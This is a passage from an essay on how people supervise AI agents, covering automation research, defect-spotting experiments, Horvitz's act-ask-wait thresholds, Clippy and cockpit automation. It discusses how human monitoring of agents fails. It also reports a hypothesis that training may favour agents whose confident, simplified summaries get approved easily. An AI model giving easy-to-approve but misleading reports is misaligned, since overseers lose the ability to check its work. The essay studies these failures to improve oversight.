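Answering that question requires comparing several degrees of automation, but few experiments had done so when *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reviewed the evidence, and their results were "somewhat mixed". The paper describes a common assumption that a medium degree is best because it brings some of the benefits of automation while keeping the person involved enough to take over.

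In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments on automation. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though less clearly. Situation awareness got worse, and so did performance after the automation failed. The harm was most likely when machines went beyond analysing information and selected an action.

For the trip agent, that boundary lies between ranking the available flights and choosing one. A designer could leave the choice of flight to the traveller. But the agent also selects an action whenever it decides which website to trust or which hotel rule applies, and asking the traveller to make all those choices would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

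Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that the trade-off did not appear in realistic work settings. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their earlier reply to Kaber's 2018 critique, they had questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions for complex workplaces and asked why design guidance remained tied to a model of "questionable predictive value".

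Several things could explain the difference. Laboratory participants are often students who learned the task that day, while professional operators have years of experience that they don't lose in one automated session. A laboratory task also tends to have one screen and one automated aid, so a person who has lost track has nowhere else to look. Professional operators have alarms, written procedures and colleagues to help them work out what has happened. The difference may also be partly statistical, because professional crews are hard to recruit and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

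Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but most of them give little reason to be reassured about the traveller. If experience, procedures and colleagues protect professionals, she is closer to the student in front of the moving boxes. But her task is as untidy as real work, and neither group of experiments studied a machine that works out its own steps.

### "Looks fine to me"

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people supervise software agents. Pattie Maes, who argued for such agents against Shneiderman in 1997, is a co-author. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly.

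Some interviewees had deliberately stopped paying close attention to the AI's work, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said they stopped checking once the AI had done well for a while. Others noticed only later that their attention had lapsed. One found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

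For the main experiment, the researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small features with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in a feature, they had to pass hidden checks, which the researchers told them in advance covered only basic functionality.

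Each participant experienced each of the three conditions twice. In the no-defect condition, the agent's code was correct. In the silent-defect condition, the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. In the blatant-defect condition, the code failed the checks, and a comment beside the result pointed out the problem. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants.

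Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. This is how far they got:

| What the participant did | Tasks | Defect fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks | 6 | No |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
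| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 | No |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 | No |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 | No |
| Made a targeted check, recognized the defect and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 | Yes |

In one task, participants asked the agent for a function that added up a member's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Catching the error required a targeted check, in which a participant entered a charge and an equal refund and noticed that the balance was not zero. For the traveller, a targeted check would be comparing the new arrival time with the time of her meeting. Seeing that a confirmation e-mail has arrived is closer to rerunning the example.

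People who missed a defect usually did not suspect it. In 34 of the 43 misses, or 79%, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that the work is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. If a product measured attention by counting clicks and keystrokes, careful supervisors could easily look idle. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate who would find a defect.

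Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference, so people can apparently get used to agents without getting better at checking the agents' work.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Overall, it did not, as participants caught 39% of silent defects before the visible failure and 40% after it. But the timing seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

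The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that one success is enough to undo the effect of a failure. If they had resolved three more defects, their rate would have been 36%, close to the overall average. The defects also varied in difficulty, with resolution rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and different groups met different tasks at different points. The researchers allowed for this and still found a difference, but they call the result suggestive. The figures also contain a minor discrepancy, since the two groups together resolved 13 of 35 defects, which is 37%, not 40%.

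Participants also improved after feedback, a more encouraging result that has received less emphasis. After the researchers showed them how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but more of them recognized the defect in what they found. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, telling people about mistakes they missed is a plausible way to improve their supervision, although someone has to find those mistakes first.

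The experiment has no group that wrote the code without an agent, so it shows that people often miss an agent's errors but not that delegation caused them to miss more. Programmers also overlook errors in their own work. It is also unclear which way the setting biased the result. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so deserved less effort, while another came to suspect a trap and checked harder.

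### Does supervising wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents for a long time weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person using an agent must supervise it while pursuing her own goal, judging whether each step is correct and safe and what might follow from it. The agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests for approval lead to approval fatigue. Under this load, people rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests.

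People who hand over their thinking to AI have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh other views or doubt an answer, and this may do lasting harm. The paper cites studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills, as well as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays.

Supervisors' fatigue may also affect how agents are trained. Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. Tired users approve work quickly, and if developers count those approvals as success, training may favour agents whose confident summaries and simplified plans are easy to approve. Those agents would be even harder to supervise carefully, so later approvals would be even less reliable as evidence of good work.

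The evidence for these steps is strongest on the point that people often supervise AI badly in the moment, and the silent defects in the Python experiment add to it. Evidence of lasting decline is thinner, and much of it comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than people who supervised an agent. An essay writer who lets a chatbot draft her paragraphs may lose practice in writing, but we can't infer from this what happens to someone who spends a year reviewing an agent's bookings. The slogan also conflates the loss of skill over months with tiredness during a session, which may go away after a night's sleep.

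Nobody has yet observed the feedback loop as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and infer it from separate findings, including that people prefer and trust overly agreeable AI models. Testing it would require tracking whether the quality of people's approvals affects the behaviour of an agent trained on them.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. This distinction is fair, but it does not rule out adaptation. Participants in the Python experiment improved within one session. However, they did so after the researchers had shown them how they were doing, and outside a laboratory a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

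One of the paper's proposals is to supply that missing feedback by planting known errors in an agent's output. The organization would see whether its staff caught them, and give people who missed them a break or more training. In 1983, Bainbridge considered a related idea, making failures more frequent to keep operators alert, but advised against it because operators would stop trusting the machine. Staff who know that their employer plants errors may still trust the agent, since they can blame the employer for the mistakes. But if one visible failure prompts only one careful check, the employer would have to plant errors constantly, and staff would spend much of their time finding them.

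### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) study supervision in a computational biology laboratory whose members test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The report covers three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it beforehand by setting limits and giving guidance.

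When the team audited how an agent had reached its answer, they found an error that checking the answer alone would have missed. The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast they moved in each condition. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all the others. Its answer still fell within the accepted range because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

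The same thing could happen to the traveller. An itinerary that gets her to the meeting on time may look like a success even if the agent paid for it with a voucher she was saving for a family visit.

The biologists could spot the problem because they knew how the analysis should be done and were willing to trace it. For most users, the tracing alone would take too long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer. Auditing the work would have meant reading 7,230 words, and most people would rather look up the answer themselves.

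People monitoring an agent need the same understanding but have less time to apply it. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, watched whether the lines for the left and right legs on a graph rose and fell in opposition. They should, because a walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

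Even that sign can't reveal every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them may shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks right, but each label describes the wrong moment. Ryo explained this with graphs of the data. His team did not watch agents continuously as they worked, so the case shows what a person monitoring an agent would need to look for, but gives much less evidence of how well people monitor.

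Passi and Singh conclude that agent builders should show users a few signs they can act on, instead of a scrolling log of everything the agent does. That is sensible, but someone has to know which signs to show, as Ryo knew about flies' legs. For the trip agent, a designer might choose the arrival time, the total cost and anything nonrefundable, but these would not have revealed the spent voucher.

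Members of the laboratory disagreed about how much to steer the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the form of the result, and let it choose the method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, background and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only have to assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but it cost more to run with the maximal prompt because it used more computation.

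Long prompts also take time to write. To steer an agent well, people have to foresee what it might get wrong, which takes the kind of knowledge Bainbridge thought they could gain only through practice. The traveller could tell her agent the latest acceptable arrival time, her spending limit, which hotel nights she needs, what to do with her vouchers and what to write to each colleague. Thinking of all that might take her as long as rebooking the flight herself.

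## When should an agent act, ask or leave the user alone?

The traveller does not have to foresee everything if her agent can ask when something comes up. But the agent saves her little work if it asks about every detail, and it will sometimes buy the wrong ticket if it never asks. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, proposed a way to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Horvitz wanted software that combined agents with direct manipulation, the two sides of the Maes and Shneiderman debate.

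### LookOut

Horvitz developed his ideas with LookOut, an add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct and save. If it could not identify a day for the appointment, it showed her the most likely week.

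The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort messages. Horvitz's group trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then kept learning from its user by storing a message as another relevant example if she opened the calendar soon after reading it.

Equal halves are convenient for training, but less than half of most people's e-mail is about meetings, so the classifier will overestimate how often the user wants help unless the designer corrects for this. An overestimate would hardly matter in a program that only ranked messages, but LookOut acted on the probability itself, so it would interrupt too often.

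Horvitz's group also studied when people were ready for help by recording how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduling service themselves. Users spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

The paper's twelve principles fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Principles | In LookOut |
|---|---|---|
| Being worth having | 1. Offer something better than doing the job by hand | It fills in the appointment |
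| Deciding what to do | 2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals<br>3. Time help to suit her attention<br>4. Weigh costs and benefits<br>5. Ask about the uncertainties that matter | It estimates what she wants, waits while she reads, then acts, asks or does nothing |
| Limiting the harm of a wrong guess | 6. Let her start and stop the service directly<br>7. Make wrong guesses cheap<br>8. Do less when unsure<br>9. Let her refine the result | It has an icon she can click at any time, offers that disappear if she ignores them, and drafts she can edit |
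| Working together over time | 10. Behave politely<br>11. Remember recent exchanges<br>12. Keep learning | It apologizes before it disappears, and learns from her e-mail |

Horvitz based principles 6 to 9 on the assumption that the program will guess wrong. Wrong guesses did little harm in LookOut, because they still left the user near the right page of her calendar. The trip agent can follow principle 8 by holding a seat instead of buying one, but once it has bought a nonrefundable ticket, there is nothing left to refine. Horvitz reported no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so his principles rest on reasoning and on his group's experience building such systems.

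### What went wrong with Clippy

Some of that experience came from Lumière, a project that Microsoft Research started in 1993 to work out what help people needed with software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which people did tasks in Excel with what they thought was an experimental help system. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who typed it while watching a copy of the screen and did not know what tasks the users had been given.

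The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. When users tried the feature it mentioned, the expert took this as a sign that the guess was correct and gave more of the same advice. The experts eventually became more cautious and began to write things like "if you are trying to do x, then...". Software that learns from its users' reactions can make the same mistake, because people may follow a suggestion they never needed.

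The Lumière prototype for Excel looked for signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, undoing an action or pausing after a burst of activity. It estimated what the user needed help with and, separately, the probability that she would welcome help at that moment. If that probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with advice. The window had a slider, called a "volume control", for raising or lowering the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed, and it did not reappear until the program's estimate of her needs had changed.

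In 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, an animated character that was a paper clip by default and became known as Clippy. It covered far more topics than the prototype but kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only her most recent actions. It used probabilistic models only when she asked for help. A separate set of simple rules determined when the character appeared with a tip. In *Lumiere Project*, his account of the work, Horvitz recalls that his group had worried these appearances would distract people.

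The Assistant's best-remembered rule was that if someone typed "Dear", a name and a line break, it said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "the mistake" in his memoir, *Hardcore Software*. Users who accepted the offer got a complicated series of options, most of which they never used. Sinofsky rejects the researchers' explanation that Microsoft had used too little of their technology. He thinks the technology was not good enough for a product with so many commands, and that the researchers were partly responsible for the result. Microsoft retired the Assistant two releases later.

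Better inference alone would not have made the letter tip useful. Somebody who types "Dear Anna" is very probably writing a letter, but most people can do that without help. The program also needed Lumière's other estimate, the probability that the user would welcome assistance, and should have lowered it each time she declined. According to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a piece from a group of computing historians, a Microsoft engineer later said that the Assistant was optimized for first-time use. Even new users came to hate it once they had seen the same suggestion several times.

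Salon (1997) complained that unsolicited bad advice is much more annoying than no advice. The bigger that difference, the surer a program should be before it acts.

### How sure is sure enough?

Horvitz's rule compares four outcomes, since the program can act or not and the user can want the action or not. The arithmetic is simplest if everything is measured against doing nothing. Let B be what the user gains when the program does something she wants, and C what she loses when it does something she doesn't want. If p is the probability that she wants it, the expected value of acting is:

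pB − (1 − p)C

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(B + C) > C, so the program should act when p is greater than C/(B + C).

For the trip agent, we can measure B and C in minutes of the traveller's time. Suppose the agent can hold a seat free of charge, which saves her 3 minutes if she wants the seat and takes her 1 minute to undo if she doesn't. With B = 3 and C = 1, the agent should hold the seat if it is more than 25% sure she wants it. Buying a nonrefundable ticket also saves her 3 minutes if it's the right one, but a wrong ticket costs her, say, as much as she earns in 297 minutes. The threshold is then 297/300, or 99%.

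Horvitz then added the option of asking. Suppose a question costs d and the answer always settles the matter. The agent will then act only when the traveller wants it to, so asking is worth pB − d. This is better than doing nothing when p is above d/B. It is better than acting when d is less than (1 − p)C, the expected loss from acting wrongly, which means when p is below 1 − d/C. If she needs 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, to read and answer the question, the results are:

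| | Holding a seat (C = 1) | Buying a nonrefundable ticket (C = 297) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | p below 0.10 | p below 0.10 |
| Ask | p from 0.10 to 0.70 | p from 0.10 to 0.999 |
| Act | p above 0.70 | p above 0.999 |

At a probability of 50%, holding the seat without asking is worth 1 minute on average and asking is worth 1.2 minutes, so the choice makes little difference. Buying the ticket without asking loses an average of 147 minutes, while asking is still worth 1.2.

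Higher stakes raise only the upper limit. The lower one stays at 0.10 because a question that always settles the matter removes the risk of a wrong purchase, so the agent only has to consider whether the user is likely enough to want the action to justify an 18-second question. Being able to ask also means the agent should be more cautious about acting on its own. If it can't ask, it should hold the seat once it is 25% sure, but if it can, it should wait until it is 70% sure before holding the seat without asking.

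How much of the traveller's time a question takes depends on what she is doing. If she is at dinner with a client, an interruption might take a full minute. Asking is never the best option once d exceeds BC/(B + C). For the seat, that limit is 0.75 minutes, so the agent should go back to the 25% rule and hold the seat without asking. For the ticket, the limit is 2.97 minutes, so the agent should still ask if it is between 33% and 99.7% sure.

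The calculation's weakest assumption is that the user's answer always reflects what she wants. Suppose that the traveller, tired of questions, approves one unwanted purchase in twenty without noticing. Asking about an unwanted ticket then loses her almost 15 minutes on average. Asking is better than leaving her alone only if the agent is already about 85% sure that she wants the ticket, compared with 10% when her answers were assumed to be reliable. At 50%, asking loses her about 6 minutes on average, so requesting approval does not make a poor guess safe. The calculation also assumes that the user's judgment is better than the agent's, which may not hold for every decision.

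LookOut had default values for these gains and losses, but its users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would probably find it easier to say "don't ask me about anything under $50" than to put a number on their annoyance.

### When a question can wait

An agent with a question can also choose when to ask it. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) considered an alert worth sending immediately if letting the user find out later would do more harm than the disruption of interrupting her now.

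Suppose the traveller loses an average of $1 for every minute she doesn't know about a change in fares, that interrupting her dinner is as bad as losing $20, and that she will look at her phone in half an hour anyway. Alerting her now prevents a $30 loss, so it is worth a net $10. If she were going to look in ten minutes, an alert would prevent only a $10 loss, so the agent should wait.

These quantities are hard to estimate. To judge whether someone was busy, the researchers proposed combining their calendar, the time of day, the sounds in their office and their computer activity. For the cost of delay, they trained a classifier to estimate how urgent an e-mail was. Microsoft's page on *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* describes the resulting system, Priorities, which the company began using internally in 1998. Priorities sorted e-mail by the expected cost of reading it late and forwarded the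 most urgent messages to people's mobile phones.

Their simplified model assumes that each type of message loses value at a constant rate. This fits a traveller whose fare is rising slowly better than one who wants the last seat on a plane. Delay does the second traveller no harm until someone else buys the seat, and then she misses her meeting. The researchers noted that real losses may not be steady. For example, once a meeting has passed, further delay in reading the invitation does little harm.

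They also worked out when to combine alerts. One alert about several messages takes more attention than an alert about one, but usually less than a separate alert for each. If none of its questions about the fare, the hotel and the colleagues is urgent, the trip agent could hold them and ask them all at once.

Ferreira uses the term "activation problem" for the choice between acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining. He imagines an agent that detects a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and a sign that its user has not moved for hours. The work warning should come first, unless the family messages say that a child is on the way to hospital. The agent can detect all three correctly and still fail by interrupting three times or starting with the wrong one. The paper is purely theoretical, and its approach, like the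 alerting model, depends on the agent knowing what matters to the user.

### Where the rule strains

LookOut only had to infer whether the user wanted to schedule something. An agent asked to "fix the trip" has no complete list of what the request could mean. The traveller might want the next flight, a train, a later meeting or a video call. The agent can be 95% sure which of five flights she would choose and still be wrong to buy any of them, because that probability covers only the options it has considered.

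Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that mixed-initiative systems in general decide how to proceed within a task but seldom question whether they have framed it correctly. An agent can therefore be confident and still have an incomplete picture of the situation. They want an agent's initiative to depend on how well it understands the situation, and they borrow a model from research on employees who take initiative at work. In that model, people should follow the rules in their core duties, use discretion where mistakes are correctable, and avoid overstepping their role. For the trip agent, holding a seat would be a matter for discretion, and calling off the meeting would be overstepping.

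Their objection applies to LookOut, but less so to a language model, which can suggest a video call even if no designer listed it as an option. The agent could ask an open question, such as "Do you need to be there in person?", before it compares flights. But to decide whether to ask, it still has to guess what its own list of options leaves out, and the formula has no term for that.

The harm from mistakes and interruptions is also hard to estimate. LookOut's designers could estimate the annoyance of an unwanted calendar window and adjust the number if users complained. The trip agent may not know that one of the colleagues is about to decide on the traveller's promotion. An error in C can easily change the decision. If the agent sets C at 27 minutes for a wrong ticket, its threshold without asking is 90%, so at 95% it buys. If the true value is 297 minutes, it should have been 99% sure.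 Hui and Boutilier point out in *Who's Asking For Help?* (2006) that a program is uncertain about people's preferences for interaction as well as their needs, so even d is a guess.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that takes 50 independent steps and gets each one right 99% of the time has only about a 61% chance of getting them all right. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

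This can make the rule give contradictory results. Suppose the whole plan has the same gains and losses as holding the seat, so the agent should ask whenever it is between 10% and 70% sure. An agent that applies the rule to each step is 99% sure every time and never asks, but if it applied the rule to the whole plan, it would be 61% sure and would ask.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent, so 61% is only an illustration. If the agent has misunderstood which meeting the traveller is going to, dozens of steps may be wrong together. A later step may also expose an earlier mistake in time to fix it, as when the agent opens her calendar to write to her colleagues and sees a different city listed there.

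To apply the rule to a whole plan, an agent would have to estimate how likely the plan is to produce what the user wants and how a mistake at one step would affect later steps. It would also need to know how long each action stays reversible. If a hotel accepts cancellations only until 6 p.m., for example, a mistaken booking becomes expensive after that. To decide whether to ask now or later, the agent would need to predict what it will learn on its own in the meantime, when the user will next be free, and how many other questions it will have by then.

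For the cancelled flight, the agent might sensibly search, hold a seat, read the hotel's terms, and then ask everything in one message before paying. If it asked earlier, the flights it asked about may turn out to be full, and asking after the payment would be useless.

### Experiments on when to offer help

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) compared help that people request with help that arrives when they pause. They recruited 66 people online to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a small grid to let a red car out. One group of 22 had no help. A second group could press a button for help and choose how many moves the AI should make. Before each puzzle, the third group chose how long a pause should trigger help and how many moves the AI should then make.

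Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent a second and by 5 cents for every move the AI made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus. The AI always used a shortest solution, so the two kinds of help differed in how they started but not in quality.

The three groups made similar progress on the five main puzzles. Both groups with help wasted fewer moves than the group without help, but neither finished with more money. The group without help kept significantly more of its money than the group with automatic help.

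Participants rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 when help came automatically and 4.1 when they had to press the button. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097) until the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used (p = 0.028) or how far they had got (p = 0.039). Ratings of the help's quality and sufficiency also differed significantly only after adjustment. Three other scales showed no significant difference even then.

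This is weaker support for automatic help than the paper's summary suggests. The amount of help and the progress were both results of the session, so adjusting for them can distort a comparison between groups. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect large effects, so they could have missed a moderate difference in performance. The experiment does show that automatic help did no obvious harm when users had set the timing themselves, which is a far milder kind of initiative than Clippy's.

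Its data on pauses are more useful to a designer. The pause before someone pressed the button was typically longer than about 92% of that person's other pauses in the same puzzle. Lumière's designers had also treated a pause as a sign that someone might need help. But in this game every second cost money, so people who paused were probably thinking. A user at home may pause for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the doorbell ringing.

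How people worked also affected when they wanted help. In the group without AI, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves said they would prefer help on request, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error said they would prefer it after failed attempts. An agent with one fixed policy for when to help would suit either the planners or the trial-and-error users badly.

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026), of the social media company Xiaohongshu, studied people who know they want something different but cannot say what. They built RED-REC, a program for users who are bored with their recommendations. After a user has scrolled through about 20 posts, a button appears. If the user taps it, the program describes what they have been seeing, offers three or four directions to explore and asks at most one further question.

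In an earlier round of interviews, the researchers described three versions of the program to 12 people. Nine preferred the one that speaks up after several minutes of browsing. People who didn't know what to request saw no point in a version that waits for requests, and a version that comments after every refresh felt intrusive. Participants also wanted the program to take less initiative during focused research, such as comparing products before a purchase.

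In a laboratory study with 28 people, RED-REC's users explored an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 for people who had to start a chat themselves. Half of the RED-REC users typed nothing, while the median chat user typed 73 characters. But RED-REC both started the conversation and offered options to click, so some of the benefit may come from the options. Users can also easily scroll past a bad suggestion from RED-REC, so the result supports offering ideas freely but doesn't justify buying tickets without asking.

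### Teaching agents what to ask

*Value of Information* (2026) revisits Horvitz's calculation with language models, but drops the assumption that one answer resolves all the agent's uncertainty. For each possible question, the agent considers the answers it might get and what it would do after each one. The question's value is how much better off the user would be, on average, than if the agent acted now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question and asks the one with the highest remaining value. It stops asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

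REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), also considers whether the user can correct its action afterwards. This is close to the difference between buying a ticket and holding a seat. The paper reports that REVOIR succeeded more often, and with fewer questions, than alternatives that included prompting a model, training one to ask clarifying questions, and choosing questions by how much information they provide.

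A question can reduce an agent's uncertainty without improving its decision. If only middle seats are left, asking a traveller whether she prefers the aisle or the window would tell the agent her preference but make no difference to the booking. A method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty could still favour that question.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer moves the model's beliefs toward the user's true goal. The agent asks only when it expects the answer to help it use its tools better, which avoids some pointless questions. In the paper's example, the agent asks after a tool fails because information was missing. Waiting for a failure works for an incomplete search form, but it wouldn't stop an agent from buying the wrong flight, because that request goes through without an error. *When and How Should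 an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a related measure of information to train language models to ask clarifying questions.

All these methods imply that the same answer from a user can be more useful at one point in a task than at another. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), earlier frameworks predicted this but did not measure it. Its experiments insert clarifications into long tasks, so their timing does not depend on whether the agent asks.

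*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, a test of whether an agent asks about the right things. Counting how often a deployed agent stops to ask does not show this. In the test, the agent receives a brief and some records and has to produce a plan. Only a simulated colleague knows some of the relevant facts, and the colleague answers only questions about a specific object. The agent may revise a rejected plan up to twice.

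Each task is an optimization problem, so a program can calculate the best plan and how much each missing fact could change that plan. This means no human has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The test also compares an agent's results with its results when it has all the facts. If it plans badly even then, its questions are not the cause.

The exact scoring requires knowing what makes a plan good. For a delivery schedule, that might be a low total cost. For the traveller, someone would first have to decide how many dollars an extra hour of sleep is worth, and she may not know that herself until the agent offers her a 5 a.m. flight.

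## What must a user and an agent know about each other to share work?

An agent can ask only about things it has recognized as uncertain. To share a whole task, the traveller needs some idea of what her agent will do while she isn't watching, and the agent needs enough information about her aims to notice when a step no longer serves them. Aircraft designers faced a similar problem in the 1980s.

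### Lessons from the cockpit

In his 1991 NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Charles Billings argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot is responsible for the flight. To command, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot also has to monitor the automation, so it must be predictable, because nobody can spot odd behaviour without knowing what is normal.

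Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, and each to know the other's intent. A computer that has only a target altitude can't distinguish a sensible entry from a typing error. If it also has the planned route, it can warn the crew that the new altitude is lower than the next mountain.

These principles were a response to automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did expect. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but a leading explanation is that the crew confused two autopilot modes. They probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the other mode the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. If so, the autopilot followed the entry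 exactly but had no information about what the crew meant.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of automation, found that automation is most likely to surprise its operators when it acts without an immediate instruction, they don't fully understand it, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The trip agent can easily meet all three conditions. It takes dozens of steps after a one-sentence request, its user has had no training, and she may see nothing until the confirmation arrives.

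A pilot can at least study a fixed list of modes, but the trip agent's behaviour may depend on how the traveller phrased her request, what appears on an airline's web page that day and what she told the agent last month. She can't learn to predict every step, but the agent can still keep to limits she knows, such as never spending more than $400 without asking.

### What a "team player" has to do

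In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues published *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*. The first challenge is to honour the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work toward a shared goal and prevent breakdowns in coordination, for example by warning the others when you can't do your part. The other challenges are that an agent should model its partners' intentions, be predictable, accept direction, make its own status obvious and interpret signals about its partners' status. It should also negotiate goals, plan jointly, help people direct their attention and limit the effort that coordination takes.

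Some of these demands conflict. Klein and colleagues pointed out that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable. If the trip agent stops asking about aisle seats because it has learned that the traveller usually accepts them, she has one fewer question to answer, but she no longer knows which questions to expect.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues reduced the list to three requirements in *Coactive Design* (2014), a method for designing robots that work with people. Each party should be observable, predictable and directable. Each requirement applies to the person as well as to the machine:

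| Requirement | What the traveller needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | It shows what it has booked and which flights it has ruled out | It can see when her meeting starts and whether she has changed the hotel herself |
| Predictable | It keeps to her spending limit | She has told it when she will be unable to answer |
| Directable | She can switch it from flights to trains halfway through | It can ask her to make a phone call that it can't make |

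To find out what a particular job needs, the designer breaks it into small tasks and lists the abilities each one requires. For each ability, the designer asks whether the user or the agent can do the work alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help, or can't do it, and whether the other could assist. An agent might be able to read the airline's refund rules but not pass the identity check on the phone. The design must then let the agent hand the call to the traveller and show the booking reference and the relevant rule on her screen.

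The Fitts list compares how well each party does a task. This analysis also identifies tasks that one party can mostly do alone but the other could help with. Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and placed first among 26 teams controlling simulated robots in disaster-response tasks. The result is encouraging, but a contest can't separate the value of the method from the team's skill.

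### Teammate or tool?

Ben Shneiderman thinks "teammate" is the wrong word for a machine and would rather have people think of machines as powerful tools. He argues that designers who copy human colleagues neglect what computers do best, such as exact recall and displaying thousands of items at once. He also fears that the word "teammate" hides who is responsible, a concern he raised in 1997 about talk of autonomous agents. One of his favourite examples is the da Vinci surgical system, whose maker tells patients that surgeons, not robots, perform the operation.

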